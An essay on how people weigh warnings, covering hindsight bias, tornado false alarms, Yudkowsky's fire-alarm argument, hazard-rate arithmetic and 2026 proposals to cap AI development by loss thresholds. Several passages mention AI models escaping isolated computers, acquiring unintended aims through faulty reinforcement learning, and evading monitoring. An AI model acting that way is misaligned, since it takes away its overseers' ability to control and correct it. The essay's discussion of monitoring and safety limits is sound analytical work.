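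Once people know the outcome, they can easily ignore most of the noise. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then judge how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who had been told that the British won gave it 57 percent. Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of this effect, called *hindsight bias*, in 2004 and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which means that a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than about 65 percent of people who don't know it would.

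Hindsight bias also affects people's memory of their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When students later believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

The bias makes old warnings look clearer than they were, so the people who ignored them seem more foolish. It doesn't explain why people say nobody warned them. Ordinary forgetting explains that better, since few people remember a warning they had no reason to act on.

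In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, Lukas Gloor (2024), who writes about AI risk, lists developments that he missed and thinks he could have foreseen. He expected too large a difference between countries with and without Covid-19 lockdowns because he forgot that people would choose to stay home once hospitals filled up. He also didn't foresee that something like ChatGPT would alarm people who had never thought about AI risk, or that companies would routinely connect early general AI to the internet. Writers on AI risk had spent years discussing whether a dangerous AI could escape from an isolated computer.

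Gloor calls such forecasts "incongruent" because the forecaster predicts one quantity well but leaves the rest of the world as it was. A forecaster who thinks only about doubling times can fail to notice that they have predicted a city where everyone knows somebody with Covid-19 and the restaurants are as busy as ever, a combination few people would believe. Gloor suggests writing out detailed scenarios, which make such contradictions easier to spot.

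He admits that hindsight bias may explain his feeling that he could have known, but the comments under his post provide some evidence against this. Kaj Sotala replies that in 2015 he and Roman Yampolskiy described the financial pressure to deploy increasingly capable AI, and that he published a diagram of it in 2018. One reader had bought the book containing the diagram and read a good portion of it, but still missed the warning in chapter 22.

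### Whether false alarms destroy trust

Premise 5 implies that people respond less to a warning when earlier ones were wrong. Tornado warnings are a good test because about three quarters of American ones are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more where the recent share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher.

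Lim, Liu and Egnoto found no such effect in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), which used four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The share of false alarms in a county didn't predict whether its residents took shelter. Residents thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates didn't correlate with the local record. Hurricanes are a closer comparison with technology, because a family that evacuates loses days rather than minutes. Dow and Cutter surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996 prompted evacuation orders in South Carolina but struck further north. They report in *Crying Wolf* (1998) that the earlier false alarm had little influence on people's decisions.

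In the two tornado studies, Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, which matter most but depend on much besides trust, while Lim and colleagues relied on what people said they did. If both are roughly right, false alarms somewhat reduce people's response to later warnings but leave most of it intact. Premise 5 is therefore too strong if it means that a few failed warnings make people ignore later ones. It may be truer of technology than of weather, because a technology forecaster may make only two or three major predictions in a career, whereas a weather service issues thousands of warnings under one name and continues to be right about some of them.

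People also mistake some valid warnings for false alarms. In the 1990s, programmers warned that software storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. They spent years repairing it, little went wrong, and many people now remember the episode as a panic. People can also misread a call for caution as a forecast. The open letter of March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models gave no date for a catastrophe, but critics have cited it as a failed prediction.

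### The fire alarm argument

People who act on a warning risk embarrassment as well as money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, centres his argument about AI on the risk of embarrassment. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75 percent of the time when they were alone, but 10 percent of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

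Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real students, and only three groups reacted. If students in groups had reacted as often as students who were alone, at least one student would have reacted in 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³). Eight groups is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

Yudkowsky thinks each student was trying to seem calm while looking at the others' calm faces. In his view, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people leave when they hear one because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

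He argues that no event will do this for AGI, because any sign short of AGI itself will be open to dispute. When a machine does something impressive, people can always conclude that the task was easier than they had thought. Experts are little help, because they judge how far away a technology is by how hard their present work feels, and work at the edge of a field always feels hard. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. (Yudkowsky chose these cases because the experts were wrong, but he accepts that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right.)

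He therefore expects people waiting for a clear sign to keep waiting. Early donors to his institute who planned to give "next year" often had the same plan a year later. He suggests that anyone who thinks the date is too uncertain to act on should imagine that everybody gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within some number of years and agreed on how to respond. If acting then seems much easier, their hesitation came from other people's opinions rather than the uncertainty.

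Katja Grace of AI Impacts disputes the premise about fire alarms. Grace (2021) describes a rerun of the smoke experiment in which people sitting with actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. She thinks social pressure slows concern but doesn't stop it, because as evidence builds up, a few people risk looking foolish and it becomes easier for others to agree with them. *Beyond fire alarms*, a summary of her essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that climate change, the ozone hole and recombinant DNA all led to a great deal of caution without any single moment when worrying became acceptable.

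The events of 2026 fit Grace's account better. In July a hack at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, added to fears about swarms of AI agents acting against people's intentions. According to ChinaTalk's September podcast *ModelTalk*, the hack reached people whom years of talk about extinction had not. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him the same day. President Trump called the fears a conspiracy, but on 29 September he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a safety agreement, which he described as morally binding (Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*).

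Yudkowsky was right that no event would produce agreement. But he was wrong to expect attitudes to stay much the same until the end, as Gloor also concludes from the reaction to ChatGPT. People acted in 2026 while still disagreeing about the danger. That doesn't show they acted early enough or did enough, and Grace herself doubts that the gradual process is adequate.

### What a quiet period should teach

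Some people hear an undated warning, wait twenty years and conclude that nothing is coming. Suppose a technology has a 50 percent chance of arriving at some point in the next 40 years, with every year equally likely, and a 50 percent chance of never arriving. At the start, each of the 40 years has a 1.25 percent chance. After t years without an arrival,

chance that it ever arrives = (40 − t) / (80 − t),

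hazard for the next year = 1 / (80 − t).

| Quiet years | Chance that it ever arrives | Hazard for the next year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1.25% |
| 10 | 43% | 1.43% |
| 20 | 33% | 1.67% |
| 30 | 20% | 2.00% |
| 39 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% |

If the technology has not arrived after 20 years, it has become less likely ever to arrive, as sceptics say. But the chance that it will arrive next year has risen by a third, because the years that have passed are no longer possible dates and the remaining ones share the probability.

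The hazard doesn't rise in every case. If f is the probability density originally assigned to a date and h is the hazard, the hazard changes at the rate

h′ = h · (h + f′/f),

so it rises unless f is shrinking, in proportional terms, faster than h. Suppose instead that the technology is either impossible or has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, and that both are equally likely at first. The hazard starts at 2.5 percent. After 20 quiet years, the chance that the technology is possible at all has fallen to 26 percent and the hazard to 1.3 percent.

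The even spread over 40 years suits a technology that keeps improving towards an unknown threshold. If performance doubles every two years and the threshold could be anywhere within the next 20 doublings, each doubling that passes without a disruption rules out one level and brings the technology closer to the rest. The constant 5 percent suits an invention that depends on a lucky idea, because waiting brings it no closer. So whether a technology improved during the quiet years matters more than how many there were. Gwern's advice to revisit a failed idea at growing intervals makes sense when success depends on luck, but the intervals should probably not grow when the parts an idea needs are steadily getting cheaper.

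When a forecast names a date and misses it, that is strong evidence against the forecaster's method but much weaker evidence against the technology. Suppose a forecaster gives the technology a 90 percent chance of arriving within ten years, while the 40-year forecast gives it 12.5 percent over the same period, and a listener finds the two equally credible. If nothing happens for ten years, the listener's confidence in the forecaster should fall from 50 percent to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.875), or about 10 percent. But the 40-year forecast, which the listener now mostly believes, still gives the technology a 43 percent chance of arriving in the remaining 30 years, and a slightly higher chance per year than at the start. People who decided after the failed AI predictions of 1957 and 1965 that machines would never do original mathematics mistook strong evidence against the forecasters' methods for strong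 evidence against the technology.

The undated warning loses credibility far more slowly. Twenty quiet years only double the odds against it, from even to 2 to 1. But a warning with no final date could never be proved wrong, and nobody could calculate a hazard from it. To be useful, an undated warning needs at least a rough probability and a range of years.

### When to prepare

A hazard is enough to decide whether to prepare, even if nobody knows the date. If h is the hazard for the coming year, L is the loss that preparation would avoid and c is the yearly cost of staying ready, preparing is worthwhile when

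h · L > c.

L includes only the avoidable part of the loss. Much of Kodak's loss, for example, was probably unavoidable no matter how early its managers acted on their forecasts.

Suppose a company could avoid a loss of $300 million by spending $4 million a year to stay ready. With the 40-year forecast, the expected saving in the first year is 1.25 percent of $300 million, or $3.75 million, which is slightly less than the cost. After 20 years without a disruption, the expected saving for the next year is $5 million, so preparing is worthwhile. Many companies instead set up a task force when the warning is new and close it after years in which nothing happens.

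The rule assumes that preparation works as soon as the company pays for it. If preparation takes several years, the company has to apply the rule to the hazard it expects when preparation is finished. Suppose the hazard is 2 percent this year and doubles every year, and staying ready is worthwhile once it reaches 10 percent. The hazard will be 16 percent in three years, so a company that needs three years to prepare has to start now, even though this year's hazard is well below 10 percent.

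Yudkowsky borrows an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. If astronomers knew that aliens would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Waiting might be reasonable, but Yudkowsky would then expect a schedule showing when each piece of work has to start. Without one, he suspects that people are just putting the work off out of habit.

### Thresholds stated in advance

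Agreeing beforehand on what counts as a sign can limit later argument. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni has proposed watching for "canaries", achievements such as self-driving cars that would show artificial general intelligence (AGI) was getting close. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum discussion of his proposal, objects that there may be too little time between the canaries and AGI to do anything. Driverless taxis are now common in several American cities, but few people treat them as a sign of AGI. Yudkowsky predicted that people would discount such signs.

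Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom thought AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. An answer to his question can be proved wrong within two years, so the question tests whether a confident forecaster has any model of progress.

In late 2026 the leading AI companies began to discuss a threshold of their own. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model's loss is the average of −ln(p) over a large body of text it hasn't seen, where p is the probability it gave to the word or word fragment that actually came next. Its perplexity is e raised to that loss, and a lower perplexity means better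 prediction.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that prediction error in OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and that the company began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics when it upgraded to a model at about 0.76. If these figures are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right continuation rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects major new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, and he concedes that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which level.

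He wants developers to agree on numerical limits that they will not cross until they are better at monitoring AI. Reaching a limit would then give everyone the same reason to act at the same time, much as Yudkowsky says a fire alarm does. A developer wouldn't need to know what abilities lie beyond the limit to stop at it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his own company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the data but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The main one is that loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

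| Model | Loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Anyone watching only loss would have seen little change while time horizons were doubling every few months.

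Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best models (52 percent as fast, with a range of 35 to 75 percent). If leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

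Kaplan also thinks a developer could easily game the measure by changing its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. A limit on the first stage would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models with unintended aims. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

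Kaplan's measures are closer to the danger, but they are harder to compare and easier to dispute. Loss is easier to compare, as Microsoft showed within days when it ran one of its own models on OpenAI's test text and got a loss of 0.819. That figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's because both companies divide text into fragments in the same way. Other companies divide text differently and would first have to agree on a common unit. On this evidence, a limit on loss alone would miss too much, but it could be one of several limits, any of which would be enough to stop a developer.

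### Who has to act, and when

A threshold does little unless something happens when a model crosses it. Gloor regrets that people didn't prepare sooner to tie safety tests to an industry-wide slowdown, which has left each company to handle the tests in its own way. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed Pachocki's idea on 30 November and suggested that the first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model (News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). But Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) points out that their proposal has no number, no deadline and nobody to judge whether a company has complied. Until these are added, the proposal has the same weakness as an undated warning.

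Anthropic's commitments, announced the same day, are more definite. The company says it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The wait starts when a model is finished, so nobody has to agree on a score or predict a date. However, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check whether Anthropic keeps such promises, and that the company itself decides which work is exempt as safety research. The blogger says he has heard the same warnings since 2019 from companies that keep selling new models.

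This is premise 5 in a different form. The author accuses Anthropic of having an interest in the warning and giving up little to make it, not of missing a date. If he is right about the cause of his distrust, letting independent auditors see the training schedule would do more to restore his trust than a better forecasting record.

Stopping alone can also put a company behind. OpenAI says that it lost ground to its competitors by pausing in September, which is why it wants common standards. But agreeing with competitors to slow down carries legal risk. Six days after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown, four customers sued, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to hold back their products.

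### The case against acting on every warning

Readiness costs money every year, and in most years nobody uses it. With an annual hazard of 1.67 percent, a company that prepares has a more than 98 percent chance of not needing its preparations that year. Suppose a government hears 100 unrelated warnings, each with an estimated annual hazard of 1 percent and an avoidable loss of $1 billion, and can prepare for each at $8 million a year. Under the rule, the government should prepare for all of them, since spending $800 million a year avoids an expected annual loss of $1 billion. If the true hazards are half as large, the government loses $300 million a year on average.

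Such errors are more likely than they seem, because the warnings that pass the test will tend to be the most exaggerated. Anyone can also make a tiny hazard pass by claiming a large enough loss. Etzioni compares the case for worrying about superintelligence to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward or punishment is reason enough to believe in God. The comparison is a good reason to distrust the rule when the hazard is little more than a guess and the loss is almost unlimited. It is a weaker reason when the people closest to a technology give it a substantial chance of arriving within a few years, as several of the forecasters in late 2026 did.

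Preparing for several warnings at once reduces the waste. Cash reserves, or a factory that can make more than one product, would help a company through many different disruptions, so it can compare their cost with the combined hazard. A company can also prepare without announcing it, so that a false alarm wastes money but doesn't damage public trust. Governments are less able to prepare quietly, because many of their preparations need voters or other countries to cooperate. For them, c should include the chance that people will respond less to the next warning. Simmons and Sutter's results suggest that this effect is real, but not large enough to justify withholding warnings.
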